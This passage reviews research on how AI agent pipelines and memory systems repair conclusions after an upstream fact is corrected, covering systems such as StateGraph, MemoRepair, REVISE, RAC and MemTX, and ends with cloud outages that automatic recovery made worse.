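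After every correction, each stored conclusion agrees with the facts in memory. The agent has just recomputed every conclusion that can be reached from the corrected fact by a recorded path. For every other conclusion, the inputs in its certificate haven't changed, so the same answer still follows from them. A wrong fact that nobody has corrected yet will still produce wrong conclusions.

### How much work a selective record saves

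Chae and colleagues ran the supply-chain episodes with live repairs to see how different records perform. These are the results with GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent did after a correction | Stale conclusions reached | Conclusions redone per episode | Wrong final answers per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0 | 0.53 |
| Withdrew all descendants, redid none | – | 0 | 0.71 |
| Redid those on a one-at-a-time record | 83% | 2.8 | 0.14 |
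| Redid those on a random record | 64% | 6.6 | 0.21 |
| Redid those on a language model's record | 97% | 6.0 | 0.05 |
| Redid those on a smallest-certificate record | 98% | 4.6 | 0.04 |
| Redid all descendants | 100% | 10.8 | 0.02 |

The smallest certificates saved 57% of the rework compared with redoing everything, and the language model's record saved 44%. With DeepSeek, neither record led to any wrong answers. To produce the language model's record, a model was given each conclusion with its rule and listed the facts that supported the conclusion. The model was not told about certificates, but when a conclusion followed correctly from its inputs, the list contained a certificate more than 99.8% of the time. The random record had the same number of arrows at each conclusion but did far worse, so the results depend on which inputs the record includes.

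The remaining failures occurred when the proof's conditions were not met. Luna miscalculated about 1% of its conclusions, and these mistakes account for every stale conclusion that the language model's record missed. Missing inputs had a larger effect. When Chae and colleagues made a random quarter of the required facts unavailable, Luna gave 1.76 wrong answers per episode even with a complete record, compared with 0.04 when all the facts were available. In a pipeline, an agent that has to redo its work may need inputs that only another agent has.

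A record made to support the stored answer can even help correct the agent's own mistakes. In one episode, two of four facts held and the rule required two, but Luna wrongly stored "no". Its record therefore listed the two facts that supported "no". One of these was wrong, and when the audit corrected it, Luna revisited the conclusion and changed it to "yes", which had been the right answer even before the correction.

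Having DeepSeek compile the record took about 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text that language models process) per episode but saved only 2,000 to 2,600 tokens of rework. Ordinary software programmed with the rules can record the arrows with almost no computation. Using a language model for this makes sense only if redoing a conclusion takes a lot of work, for example if each one takes an agent an hour of research.

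Another way to save work is to redo the conclusions closest to the correction and continue only where the result changes. This took 6.8 repairs per episode, with 0.04 wrong answers. The method needs a complete record and a clear test of whether a result has changed. Such a test is easy for a yes-or-no answer but hard for a written report.

The amount of rework that can be avoided depends on the rules. With rules such as "exactly two of four", where an extra true fact can overturn the answer, the smallest certificates avoided only about 23% of the rework. On MemoryAgentBench, almost none could be avoided. Each lookup determines the next one, so every input is needed, and 94% to 100% of the stored answers downstream of an update changed. Repairs based on a language model's record were about as accurate as repairs based on a perfect one, but they involved nearly as much rework.

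### Dependencies that nobody wrote down

The supply-chain assistant had the rule behind every conclusion. In ordinary conversations, people rarely state such rules, and a new remark may undermine an old conclusion without mentioning it. *STALE* (2026) tested language models on 400 conflicts in which a later remark implicitly made an earlier memory out of date. It found that models could identify a memory as outdated and still not act on the new information, and that conflicts that also affected other memories were especially hard.

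Wang and colleagues, who gave the example of the Friday review and the flight, built a system called StateGraph for such cases. It looks for pairs of stored statements that may depend on each other, using clues such as a shared subject or the word "because". A language model then judges whether the second statement in each pair would still hold if the first were no longer valid and all other evidence stayed the same. If the second would fail, StateGraph records a strict dependency. If the first only contributed to the second, it records a weak dependency. If the second is unaffected, the two merely share a topic, and StateGraph records nothing.

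When a fact changes, StateGraph follows these links. It withdraws a strictly dependent result unless other current evidence fully supports it. That evidence must not rest on the failed fact or on the result itself. If a weakly dependent result has no other support, StateGraph labels it "uncertain" and searches no further along that path.

In one test case, an assistant had noted that a parcel was going to 12 Elm Street. It had printed a courier label with that address, estimated a Thursday delivery from the label's route, and queued an email to notify Lena. It had also noted that the parcel contained a gift card with a handwritten message. The customer then changed the address to 88 Oak Avenue. StateGraph withdrew the label, the estimate and the email, but kept the note about the gift card. The email hadn't been sent yet, so StateGraph only had to block it.

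The requirement that other evidence *fully* support a result matters. Chae and colleagues also tried a looser rule, adapted from an earlier repair system, that kept any conclusion with at least one unaffected input. The rule never triggered a repair, because every conclusion in their test had at least two inputs and audits corrected one fact at a time.

StateGraph's counterfactual question resembles the one-at-a-time test, but its weak links partly protect against the same failure. In the example with P, Q and R, it should record three weak links where the simpler test records none. After P and Q had both failed, it should mark the conclusion as uncertain. But it wouldn't mark results further downstream, so those would stay in use.

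### Results by cascade depth

Wang and colleagues tested StateGraph on 50 cases they wrote themselves. In ten, nothing depended on the changed fact. In the others, the consequences reached one, two, or three or more steps downstream. The scores below, out of 100, combine how many of a system's withdrawals were right with how many of the stale results it found. CUPMem is a memory system that also searches for knock-on effects, and "full history" means that a model received the whole conversation.

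| System | One step (15 cases) | Two steps (15 cases) | Three or more (10 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateGraph | 82.7 | 79.3 | 75.1 |
| CUPMem | 75.8 | 62.9 | 49.1 |
| Full history | 72.5 | 57.8 | 42.6 |
| StateGraph without following links | 71.2 | 38.4 | 17.9 |

When the affected result is one step away, the new remark is often close enough to it in topic for a model to notice the conflict directly. Further downstream, the two may share no words, which would explain why the other systems fall behind. The last row supports this explanation, since StateGraph loses most of its advantage on these more distant results when it can't follow links.

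The sample is small, however. The ten deepest cases together contain about 30 stale results. Wang and colleagues ran no significance tests and no longer have a record of how many runs they pooled. The same language model also proposes the links, checks them and judges whether other evidence is sufficient, so one error can pass all three stages.

It is also unclear how StateGraph found so many stale results. Its search for candidate pairs found only 62.5% of the dependencies that the annotators had listed, yet StateGraph withdrew 89% of the results it should have. Wang and colleagues explain that some dependencies lead to results that stay valid, so missing them does no harm. This accounts for the difference only if the great majority of the missed dependencies were harmless. Otherwise, StateGraph must have reached many results through links that the annotators hadn't listed.

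### Withdrawing everything, then restoring some

StateGraph evaluates each link to determine what to withdraw, and the old results stay in use in the meantime. MemoRepair, the system presented in *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026), instead starts by withdrawing every descendant of the corrected item. It then builds replacements for some of them and puts a replacement into use only if it and everything it was built from have passed a set of checks.

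Repairs cost money, so MemoRepair attempts only the set of repairs with the highest total of *w*ᵢ − λ*c*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is the value of repair *i*, *c*ᵢ is its cost, and λ sets how heavily cost counts. The set can include a repair only if it also includes the repairs that repair needs.

Suppose someone corrects an invoice total that three stored results depend on. The monthly spending uses the total, a budget forecast uses the monthly spending, and an illustrated presentation uses the forecast. Let λ be 0.5.

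| Repair | Needs | Value | Cost | Value − 0.5 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly spending | – | 1 | 6 | −2 |
| Forecast | monthly spending | 6 | 2 | +5 |
| Presentation | forecast | 1 | 8 | −3 |

The monthly spending isn't worth repairing on its own, but the forecast depends on it, and repairing both scores +3. Repairing the presentation too would lower the total to 0. The best choice is therefore to repair the monthly spending and the forecast and leave the presentation withdrawn.

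With three repairs, a person can compare the options by hand, but each additional repair doubles the number of possible sets. Zhao and colleagues therefore turn the choice into a minimum-cut problem, which fast methods can solve. The network in this problem resembles pipes running from a source to a drain. Each repair with a positive score gets a pipe from the source, with a capacity equal to its score. Each repair with a negative score gets a pipe to the drain, with a capacity equal to the size of its loss. A pipe with unlimited capacity runs from each repair to every repair it depends on.

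The task is to separate the source from the drain by cutting pipes with the smallest possible total capacity. In the example, water can flow only from the source to the forecast (capacity 5), on to the monthly spending, and from there to the drain (capacity 2). Cutting the first pipe would give up the forecast's gain of 5, while cutting the last accepts a loss of only 2 on the monthly spending. The smaller cut leaves both the forecast and the monthly spending connected to the source, so both should be repaired. Their combined score is the total of the positive scores minus the capacity of the cut, 5 − 2 = 3.

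The method finds the best set exactly, but only for the values and costs it receives. If the new monthly spending figure fails its checks, the forecast stays withdrawn too.

Zhao and colleagues tested MemoRepair on corrections in ToolBench, a collection of records of models using software tools, and MemoryArena, a collection of long series of tasks that rely on memory. On ToolBench, MemoRepair restored 45% of the results it had a way to repair, at 57% of the cost of attempting every feasible repair, which restored 49%. On MemoryArena, it restored 33% at 76% of the cost, compared with 36% for attempting every feasible repair. MemoRepair chose well which repairs to attempt, but more than half of the repairable results stayed out of use even when it attempted them all.

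No stale result stayed in use, but this follows from withdrawing all descendants and assumes a complete record. When Zhao and colleagues deleted 1% of the arrows from the record, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use. When they deleted 5%, the share rose to 61.8%. These figures are consistent with a typical item depending on the corrected fact through a single chain of about 19 arrows, because the chance that all 19 survive a 1% loss is 0.99¹⁹, or 83%. In the supply-chain graphs, which were much shallower, losing 10% of the arrows made only 15% of stale conclusions unreachable. Pipelines with longer chains therefore need more complete records.

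### Too little invalidation or too much

After a fact is corrected, a system can invalidate too few conclusions and leave wrong ones in use, or invalidate too many and discard sound work. Wang and colleagues switched off one part of StateGraph at a time and measured both errors.

| Version of StateGraph | Sound results withdrawn | Stale results left in use |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5.2% | 10.8% |
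| No counterfactual question | 19.0% | 13.0% |
| No search for other support | 21.0% | 10.0% |
| Everything it reaches counts as stale | 25.0% | 9.5% |
| No following of links | 7.0% | 58.0% |

On these cases, marking everything within reach as stale caught barely more stale results than the complete version, which used careful judgement, and withdrew almost five times as many sound ones. The PACMI tests by Wang and colleagues can't reveal such a difference, because their answer key treats every downstream record as outdated, so a system can't lose marks for withdrawing all descendants. In those tests, switching off the search for knock-on effects raised wrong answers from 3 to 11 out of 300, which could be chance.

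Withdrawing a result without replacing it may be no better than leaving it alone. In the supply-chain test, the assistant gave 0.71 wrong answers per episode after withdrawing all descendants, compared with 0.53 after doing nothing. The margins of error overlap, but DeepSeek showed the same pattern, with 0.65 against 0.47. Withdrawal probably did worse because most of the withdrawn conclusions were still right, and the assistant had to guess without them.

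Zhao and colleagues report the opposite, but their scoring method guarantees that result. It deducts one point for each affected item without a replacement and another half point if the stale version is still in use. Doing nothing therefore loses 1.5 points per affected item, while withdrawing everything loses one. Because the method already ranks a missing result above a possibly stale one, it can't be used to test whether a missing result is better.

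The best choice depends on how likely a result is to be stale and how much harm it could do. If about a quarter of the descendants are stale, as in the supply-chain test, rechecking one at random is worthwhile when the harm from using a stale result would be more than about four times the cost of the check. If nearly all are stale, as in the lookup chains, rechecking is worthwhile whenever the harm exceeds the cost of the check. Agent C's payment would meet either standard, because the company may not get its money back. If a payment hasn't gone out yet, it is sensible to withdraw the approval until someone has checked it, even if the approval will probably stand. Rechecking a draft summary that nobody has asked for could wait.

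A system can also keep a doubtful result in use but attach a warning, as StateGraph does with its "uncertain" label. None of these experiments isolated the warning's effect on later answers. A warning may not be enough, because *STALE* found that a model can identify a memory as outdated and still rely on it.

### Wrong corrections and shared memories

Every correction in these experiments was supplied to the agents and counted as true. The audits in the supply-chain test, for example, never replaced a right fact with a wrong one. In ordinary use some corrections are wrong, and thorough repair spreads those too. Keeping the old versions, as PACMI and StateGraph do, makes it easier to undo a wrong correction. Waiting for a second source before withdrawing anything important would also help, but it would leave stale results in use for longer when the correction is right.

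The experiments also mostly test a single agent's memory. When several agents share a memory, each may copy a fact into its own notes or draw conclusions that the others never see. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agent memory, a retraction then has to reach every derived copy held by every agent that read the original. The survey calls this an open problem and notes that studies of shared memory rarely measure it.

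*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports one of the few tests on a shared memory. It measures staleness by whether the memory marks outdated facts as inactive and by how long a new fact takes to become visible to the agents permitted to read it. Neither measure covers a conclusion that an agent drew before the correction arrived. In the invoice example, the shared memory could pass on both measures while B's approval was still based on 900 dollars.

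## Runtime systems that limit the work a correction reopens

A correction that arrives while a pipeline is running affects more than stored conclusions, because some steps have finished, others are halfway through or haven't started, and an agent may already have sent an email or made a payment. The simplest response is to ask an agent to update the work. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, tested this on a policy memo about expanding telehealth. They changed only some notes on staff recruitment, which the memo didn't use, so the memo should have stayed the same. GPT-5.2 rewrote it in all three runs and added recruitment material in two. When they also told the model which source had changed, it added that material in all three runs.

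A program with a graph of document dependencies left the memo untouched every time, because the graph contained no path from the recruitment notes to the memo. A more informative test used an edit that did affect the memo. Every version updated the memo correctly, but only the graph version also kept the intermediate documents consistent with the memo. The graph version took 74 seconds, compared with 31 to 39 for the plain agent, because it redid the affected documents one after another.

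### Rerunning only what depends on a change

Programming researchers call the general technique self-adjusting computation. As *Incremental Query Processing on Big Data Streams* (2015) describes it, a program builds a graph of dependencies while it runs. Each value that may change has a list of the pieces of code that read it. When the value changes, the program reruns those pieces. If they write new values, the code that reads those values reruns too, until nothing is left to update.

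A rerun can also take a different path. If the corrected invoice total is 1,900 dollars, agent B refers the order to a manager, a step that wasn't in the first run. A graph with a fixed structure can't add that step, so *A Consistent Semantics of Self-Adjusting Computation* (2011) combines graphs that can change during an update with the reuse of earlier results.

The amount of work saved depends on how much the old and new runs have in common. *Efficient Parallel Self-Adjusting Computation* (2021) proves an upper bound on the work an update requires, and this bound grows with the distance between the two runs. Little work is therefore saved when a correction changes nearly everything. Maintaining the graph also takes memory and time, but for agents this overhead is small compared with a language model call.

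### Stopping when a rerun gives the same answer

Build tools, which turn source code into working programs, can save further work through early cutoff. If a programmer edits only a comment in a file, the tool recompiles the file, finds the result unchanged, and doesn't rebuild anything that depends on it. In the invoice example, a correction from 900 to 950 dollars makes B run again, but B still approves the order, so a step that uses only the approval doesn't need to rerun.

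Early cutoff is harder with language models because they can word the same answer differently each time. B might write "Approved, since the total is under the limit" in the first run and "This order can go ahead" in the second. A character-by-character comparison would find a difference and rerun the later steps unnecessarily. Treating sufficiently similar texts as equal is riskier, because it could block a correction that the later steps need, such as a change from "Pay 900 dollars" to "Pay 1,900 dollars".

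*Incremental Consistency Execution for Autonomous Intelligent Systems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares structured fields instead of whole texts. For example, a number may have to agree within a set tolerance, and a category may have to match exactly. For free text, the system extracts the conclusions and compares those.

The system can also skip the rerun. After a step's first run, the system tries the step with other inputs in a test environment and records a range over which the result stayed the same. In one example, a step decides whether a company can buy equipment directly, and the range ends at a price of 50,000. If the price rises from 42,000 to 43,500, the system keeps the decision without calling the model. If the price rises to 53,000, the step runs again. If the purchasing rules change, the system stops using the range until it has been retested.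 Because the system can't try every value, the range may still contain values that would change the result.

Li, Liu and colleagues report that their method made 0.18 expensive calls per change, compared with 0.84 for ordinary caching and 1 for redoing everything. About 1.4% of the results it kept failed an independent check. The evaluation is limited, though. Its summary gives times of 380 milliseconds for redoing everything and 65 for the new method across three kinds of task, but these figures come from one machine-diagnosis scenario. They can't be averages for all three because another scenario alone saved about 4.2 seconds per change.

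Rosen and Rosen's program doesn't use early cutoff. It gives each step an identity computed from its instructions, its inputs and the identities of the steps before it. When a step's input changes, its identity and those of all later steps change too, even if rerunning the step gives the same answer.

### REVISE, from correction to commit

*REVISE* tracks dependencies in workflows that may still be running when a correction arrives. It handles the correction in six steps:

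1. It records what each step reads. A wrapper around the shared data notes every field that a step looks up, such as an invoice's total. If a step goes through a whole list, the wrapper notes that too, so adding an item to the list counts as a change for that step. The record also covers values that determined which step ran next.
2. When a correction arrives, it compares the old and new data and finds every step that read a changed field.
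3. It marks those steps and everything downstream of them as affected.
4. It cancels, avoids, recomputes, continues or reuses each step.
5. It holds back effects on the outside world, such as payments, until the step that requested them commits, which means that its result becomes final.
6. Before each commit, it checks again that the result is still valid.

Suppose the invoice total changes from 900 to 1,900 dollars while C is still preparing the payment.

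| Agent | State when the correction arrives | Depends on the total | What REVISE does |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, approval | finished | yes | recomputes it |
| C, payment | running | yes | cancels it, then recomputes it if still needed |
| D, month's spending | not started | yes | avoids starting it with the old total |
| E, tax region | finished | no | reuses it |

If E were still running, REVISE would let it continue. If the corrected total were 950, B would approve the order again, but REVISE would still redo everything downstream of B, because it has no early cutoff.

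The final check is necessary because a step may read a field after REVISE has decided which steps are affected, or a second correction may arrive. REVISE therefore records the version of the data each step started with. Before a commit, it compares the step's reads with every change since that version and confirms that the results the step used are still current. A lock prevents a correction from arriving between this check and the commit.

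Because C hasn't committed, the supplier hasn't received any money. After a commit, REVISE can withdraw only revocable effects. An irreversible effect needs separate handling or blocks the workflow.

REVISE's records are sometimes incomplete. If a record shows that a step used the invoice but not which fields it read, REVISE treats any change to the invoice as affecting that step. If REVISE can identify only the earliest point at which the work might be wrong, it redoes everything after that point. If it can't identify a safe point, it restarts the whole workflow. In 48 test cases without detailed records, its recovery was equivalent to a full restart.

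### Fewer model calls but similar waiting times

In all 15,939 test executions, REVISE matched the result of a full restart with the latest data and produced no stale output or outside effect. However, 15,000 of these executions came from a single load test, so the tests were less varied than their number would imply. The most demanding tests were 300 runs designed to cause errors, for example by making corrections just before or after a commit. Even if these runs were a random sample, 300 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1%.

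In an application built with the agent framework LangGraph, REVISE made 56.0% fewer model calls than a full restart and 43.6% fewer than a simpler method that redoes everything after the first affected step. In an application built with another framework, LLMCompiler, the reductions were 40.6% and 31.3%. The model processed only 7.9% and 5.8% less text in that second application, so REVISE must have avoided mostly short calls.

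In the LangGraph application, REVISE used half as much model time as the simpler method, but the median request was only 5.9% faster. In replays of code reviews, the difference in completion time was about half a percent, well within the margin of error. Independent steps can run at the same time, so a request takes as long as its slowest chain of steps. Skipping a step outside that chain reduces computation but doesn't make the request finish sooner.

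The savings are more useful when many requests compete for the same machines. At full capacity, REVISE and the simpler method finished about the same number of requests within a 25-second limit, but at 30% above capacity, REVISE finished 5.4% more. Limiting rework may therefore help most when a large correction has caused an overload.

### Corrections in ordinary language

REVISE receives a correction as an exact change to the data. *CohortFlow* (Chen, Serapio and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for selecting patients from hospital records, in which a clinician can instead write a correction in ordinary language, for example that patients must be under 40. A language model translates this into a change to a structured list of criteria, and the software leaves the other criteria as they are. The system keeps a finished step only if the step is unchanged, its result is still available,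 and every step it depends on can also be kept.

In one test, a correction extended the allowed time between a high potassium reading and a procedure from 7 to 14 days. CohortFlow kept the results of both searches and redid only the time comparison and the steps after it. In another test, a correction raised the potassium threshold from 5.5 to 6.0, and CohortFlow redid the potassium search and everything that used it. Under its rule, it would have redone those later steps even if the same patients had qualified.

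A larger test measured how well the model interpreted 126 corrections. CohortFlow was about as accurate as a version that rewrote the whole list of criteria each time, scoring 77.0 out of 100 compared with 76.4. CohortFlow took 17 seconds on average, compared with 49 for the full rewrite, when the list was already complete, and 39 seconds compared with 70 when the system was still working on the list. It made 38% fewer model calls but processed 16% more text in total, because each call included more of the existing criteria. These savings come from interpreting the correction, not from reusing search results, which was tested on only three corrections.

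CohortFlow did worse on corrections that affected how criteria were combined. It used the right "and" and "or" in 86% of 35 cases, compared with 94% for the full rewrite, though this difference could be chance. It asked for clarification on one of eight deliberately ambiguous corrections, while the full rewrite did so on four. Selective rerunning can't catch a misinterpreted correction because it treats the revised criteria as correct.

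### Emails, refunds and other outside effects

Holding back an effect works only until another step needs its result. If C has to record the bank's confirmation number, it must send the payment first. *Cordon* (2026), which also holds back outside effects until a commit, stops treating them as ordinary recoverable data after the commit.

Before undoing an action, a corrector has to find out whether it happened. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how well agents recover from failures, distinguishes between a request sent, a lasting change made by the other system, and the business result. If the connection fails after the bank has paid the supplier but before C receives confirmation, C may try again and pay twice. Checking only C's final answer might not reveal the second payment.

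In the classical definition, which *POLAR* (2026) cites, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. Cancelling a flight for a fee does not fully restore it, so systems for agents often rely on compensation instead. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the saga, a database technique from 1987 in which every operation has a compensating operation. If one operation fails, the system compensates for the earlier ones in reverse order. In the paper's travel example, a failed return flight would lead the system to cancel the hotel in Cologne, then the train, the hotel in Berlin and the outbound flight, with any fees that apply. These operations are all bookings, which can be cancelled. For a sent email or a settled refund, somebody would have to devise a compensating operation, such as a second email or a request for the money back.

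*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) keeps recovery separate from the agent's reasoning. RAC logs every tool call. If a tool fails, RAC retries it if the problem seems temporary, then looks for an alternative, and finally undoes everything in the log in reverse order. It gets the matching undo tools from the developer's settings or the tools' descriptions, or uses a language model to find them.

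If RAC can't find an undo tool, it treats the action as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because many harmless actions, such as printing a line of text, have no inverse, and stopping for each of them would block normal work. But the rule also applies to sent emails, so RAC can finish a rollback even though a wrong email is still in a customer's inbox. If an undo tool exists but fails, as might happen with a settled refund, the published procedure stops and reports the error, leaving actions further back in the log in place.

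In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash but in none with the stronger GPT-5.4. Agents without RAC or SagaLLM never succeeded with either model. Three runs are too few to show that the stronger model was worse, but they suggest that a more capable model doesn't guarantee reliable recovery.

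*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to prevent irreversible mistakes by controlling a memory that several agents share. Each new record starts as tentative and must pass a series of checks. If it conflicts with an existing record, MemTX keeps the one from the source with more authority. If two different sources rank equally, it sets the new record aside for a person to review. This offers some protection against wrong corrections, but the rule compares the authority of the sources without checking whether the value is true. MemTX also blocks irreversible actions while newly written records await their checks.

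When someone retracts a record, MemTX follows its recorded descendants, withdrawing conclusions and setting aside summaries and copies to be rebuilt. It logs reversible actions as needing compensation, but doesn't carry out the compensation, and logs irreversible actions as "leaked".

| System | An email already sent | A refund already settled |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | needs a compensating action, such as a second email | needs a compensating action, such as a request for repayment |
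| RAC | assumes no side effects if it finds no undo tool | tries an undo tool if it finds one, and reports an error if the tool fails |
| MemTX | logs it as leaked | logs it as leaked |

MemTX treats every refund as irreversible, although a company may be able to cancel one before it settles. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't cover actions whose reversibility changes over time.

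In tests on 24 refund cases with five language models, MemTX was the only one of nine methods that never led to an irreversible action based on a wrong value. With GPT-5.5, a version of Cordon that could also retract records led to such an action in a quarter of the cases. On a broader set of 90 tasks, that version scored slightly higher than MemTX with GPT-5.5 (0.778 versus 0.756), but MemTX scored highest with the other four models.

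### When undoing an action disturbs other agents

In a saga, other agents can see the result of each operation before the whole sequence finishes. Suppose C pays the supplier 900 dollars for the order that needed a manager's signature, and the company then asks for a refund. Before the refund arrives, a warehouse agent sees the payment and reserves space for the goods, and D adds 900 dollars to the month's spending. After the refund, the space remains reserved, and D may leave the 900 dollars in the total or record the refund as income.

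Perera and colleagues point out that other agents may have used data from an agent that later failed, which can make their actions invalid too. The compensation is therefore an upstream change that can itself affect later work. Undoing actions in reverse order helps if all of them are in the same log, because the system then releases the warehouse space before it reclaims the payment. It doesn't help with an agent whose actions aren't in that log, or with a person who has acted on an email.

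Undoing more than necessary increases the disturbance. If C has paid 900 dollars and the true total is 950, C can send another 50. A system that can only reverse and repeat actions would reclaim the 900 dollars and then pay 950, and every agent that watches payments would have to handle both changes. RAC always rolls back everything in its log. SagaLLM tracks dependencies so that it can replan only the affected part of a trip, but repeated replanning can itself produce many compensations. In a scheduling test with permanently broken machines and no limit on computing, Perera and colleagues found that SagaLLM went through ten rounds of replanning and 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. But they had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it, and their changes may have contributed to the loop.

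### Missing records, concurrent agents and rare rollback

Systems that can undo their mistakes are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents*, the survey of agent memory, classified 435 works in June 2026. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, but only 27 (6%) offered any way to roll back stored information that had affected decisions. None reported how often recovery from corrupted data succeeded or what resources it required. The survey doesn't cover every work, but its search deliberately favoured topics such as rollback and deletion, so it probably doesn't understate how common rollback is. MemTX and REVISE appeared after the survey. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed work available by August 20, 2026, and still listed recovery that accounts for dependencies as an open challenge.

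All these methods depend on complete records. REVISE's fallback works when a record is visibly incomplete, but if an agent reads the invoice total from a file that the wrapper doesn't cover, the record will look complete and REVISE could reuse a stale result. A similar failure occurred in the MemTX tests when agents copied private information into a shared summary without declaring its source. All nine methods failed every such case with every model. Even small gaps in the records mattered in the MemoRepair tests.

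Agents that write at the same time create further problems. In the MemTX tests, an agent sometimes tried to store an old value after another agent had stored a newer one. MemTX correctly rejected the old value as late, but the agent then retried in a new transaction. Because that transaction began after the newer value arrived, the old value no longer counted as late and could replace the newer one if its source had more authority. With three of the five models, MemTX caught none of the stale writes in these cases. CohortFlow avoids such conflicts by applying corrections one at a time. REVISE uses a lock within a single program, and its tests don't cover recovery from crashes or agreement between separate machines.

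REVISE, CohortFlow, RAC and MemTX were each evaluated by their own developers. For MemTX, Li, Wang and colleagues also wrote the test cases and rebuilt five competing systems from published descriptions. They designed each group of harder cases around one component of MemTX, so that a system without that component had no way to handle them. Such cases can show what each component does, but they exaggerate MemTX's advantage on ordinary work.

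## Cloud outages made worse by automatic repair and recovery

Developers tested the recovery systems in the last section on small workloads they chose themselves. For large systems in daily use, the best evidence comes from microservices, the small programs that together make up one online product. In a web shop, for example, one program may look up a book's price, another may check the stock and a third may take the payment. These programs call one another and use the answers, much as agents in a pipeline do, and the companies that run them publish reports on their worst outages. Other programs correct them automatically by replacing invalid settings, resending failed requests and restarting crashed servers. These corrections usually help, but at Facebook, Amazon and Google they have also spread or prolonged outages.

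### Facebook, 23 September 2010

Facebook's servers kept copies of their settings in a cache, a fast temporary store. If a cached setting was invalid, an automated system replaced it with a fresh copy from a database. This works when only the cached copy is wrong. But in one outage, according to Facebook, engineers had changed the database copy to a value that the software treated as invalid. Every server tried to repair its setting by querying the database, which soon received hundreds of thousands of queries a second and couldn't keep up.

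Correcting the original value didn't end the outage. When a server got an error from the overloaded database, it treated the error as another invalid setting and deleted its cached copy, even if that copy was good. It then had to query the database again, so every failed query led to more queries. Engineers had to stop all traffic to the databases, which meant taking the site down. They let users back slowly once the databases had recovered. The outage lasted about two and a half hours, and Facebook switched off the correction system afterwards.

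A program that checks agents' figures against a reference table has a similar weakness. If the table is wrong, the checker will keep rejecting figures that no agent can correct.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, programs in Amazon's Northern Virginia region couldn't find DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services need. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the software that updates the database's network addresses. Several copies of an update program work independently. One copy checked that its list of addresses was newer than the list in use, but then ran unusually slowly. Before it applied its list, another copy installed a much newer one, which the slow copy then overwrote. A clean-up process deleted the old list, which removed every address for the database. REVISE repeats its validity check just before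 each commit to avoid relying on an outdated check.

Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., about two and a half hours after the failure began. Dependent services kept failing for much of the day.

EC2, which rents out virtual machines, had trouble first. Its management software holds a lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes with a check that needs the database. Many leases expired while the database was down, and the software can't start a new virtual machine on a server without a lease. When the database came back, the software tried to renew leases across the whole region, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and the software queued more. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14, engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. By 5:28, every server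 had a lease again.

The new virtual machines then needed network settings, but the program that distributes them had its own backlog. Health checks, which take faulty machines out of service, often ran before the settings arrived, so a healthy machine could fail one check and leave service, then pass the next and return. This switching overloaded the health-check system and triggered automatic failovers that removed more capacity. Engineers disabled those failovers at 9:36. EC2 recovered fully at 1:50 p.m., more than 11 hours after the database did.

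Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy, but an attempted repair made some data-warehouse clusters unusable. When login credentials on the clusters' machines expired, an automated process tried to replace the machines. It couldn't launch the replacements, and the half-finished repair blocked queries. AWS didn't finish restoring these clusters until early on 21 October.

### Google Cloud, June 2025

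Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from an affected customer, reproduces Google's report on an outage on 12 June. Google uses a program called Service Control to check whether each request to its cloud services is authorised and within its limits. In May, Google added a feature with a bug that could crash the program if a policy contained blank fields. Google released the code one region at a time, but no policy used the feature yet, so the bug stayed hidden. On 12 June, Google's database copied a policy change with blank fields around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

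Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty feature within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read from. The program lacked a randomised delay that would have spread out their requests. Recovery in the central US region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Engineers restored service there by limiting how fast new copies could start and sending some traffic to other databases.

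In this case the correction was right and arrived quickly, and the further damage came from so many programs recovering at once.

### How an overload outlives its cause

Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, proposed a common explanation for overloads that persist after their cause has gone. A system is stable if its load is low enough for it to recover from a temporary overload, and vulnerable if it runs well now but a large enough shock could leave it permanently overloaded. They call the shock the trigger, and whatever keeps the overload going, such as retries, the sustaining effect. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because specialists in control systems and operations research already knew such problems well.

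Companies often run systems in a vulnerable state because it costs less. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Adding a cache that answers 90% of requests lets the system handle 3,000. If the cache fails, the database receives all 3,000.

Huang and colleagues also reproduced a retry-driven failure in a real database, MongoDB. A client sent about 6,200 requests a second, waited three seconds for each answer, and resent any unanswered request up to four times. The researchers then cut the main server's processor time for a few seconds.

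| Cut in processor time | Duration | Normal load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 a second | recovered |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 a second | recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 a second | stayed overloaded |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 a second | recovered |

In the run that stayed overloaded, the client was soon making about 20,000 attempts a second, but the database completed only about 600. The server had its full processor time back, but responses took about as long as the client's timeout. Huang and colleagues show only one run per setting, so the exact thresholds are uncertain, but the results suggest that a slightly quicker repair or some spare capacity can prevent a long outage.

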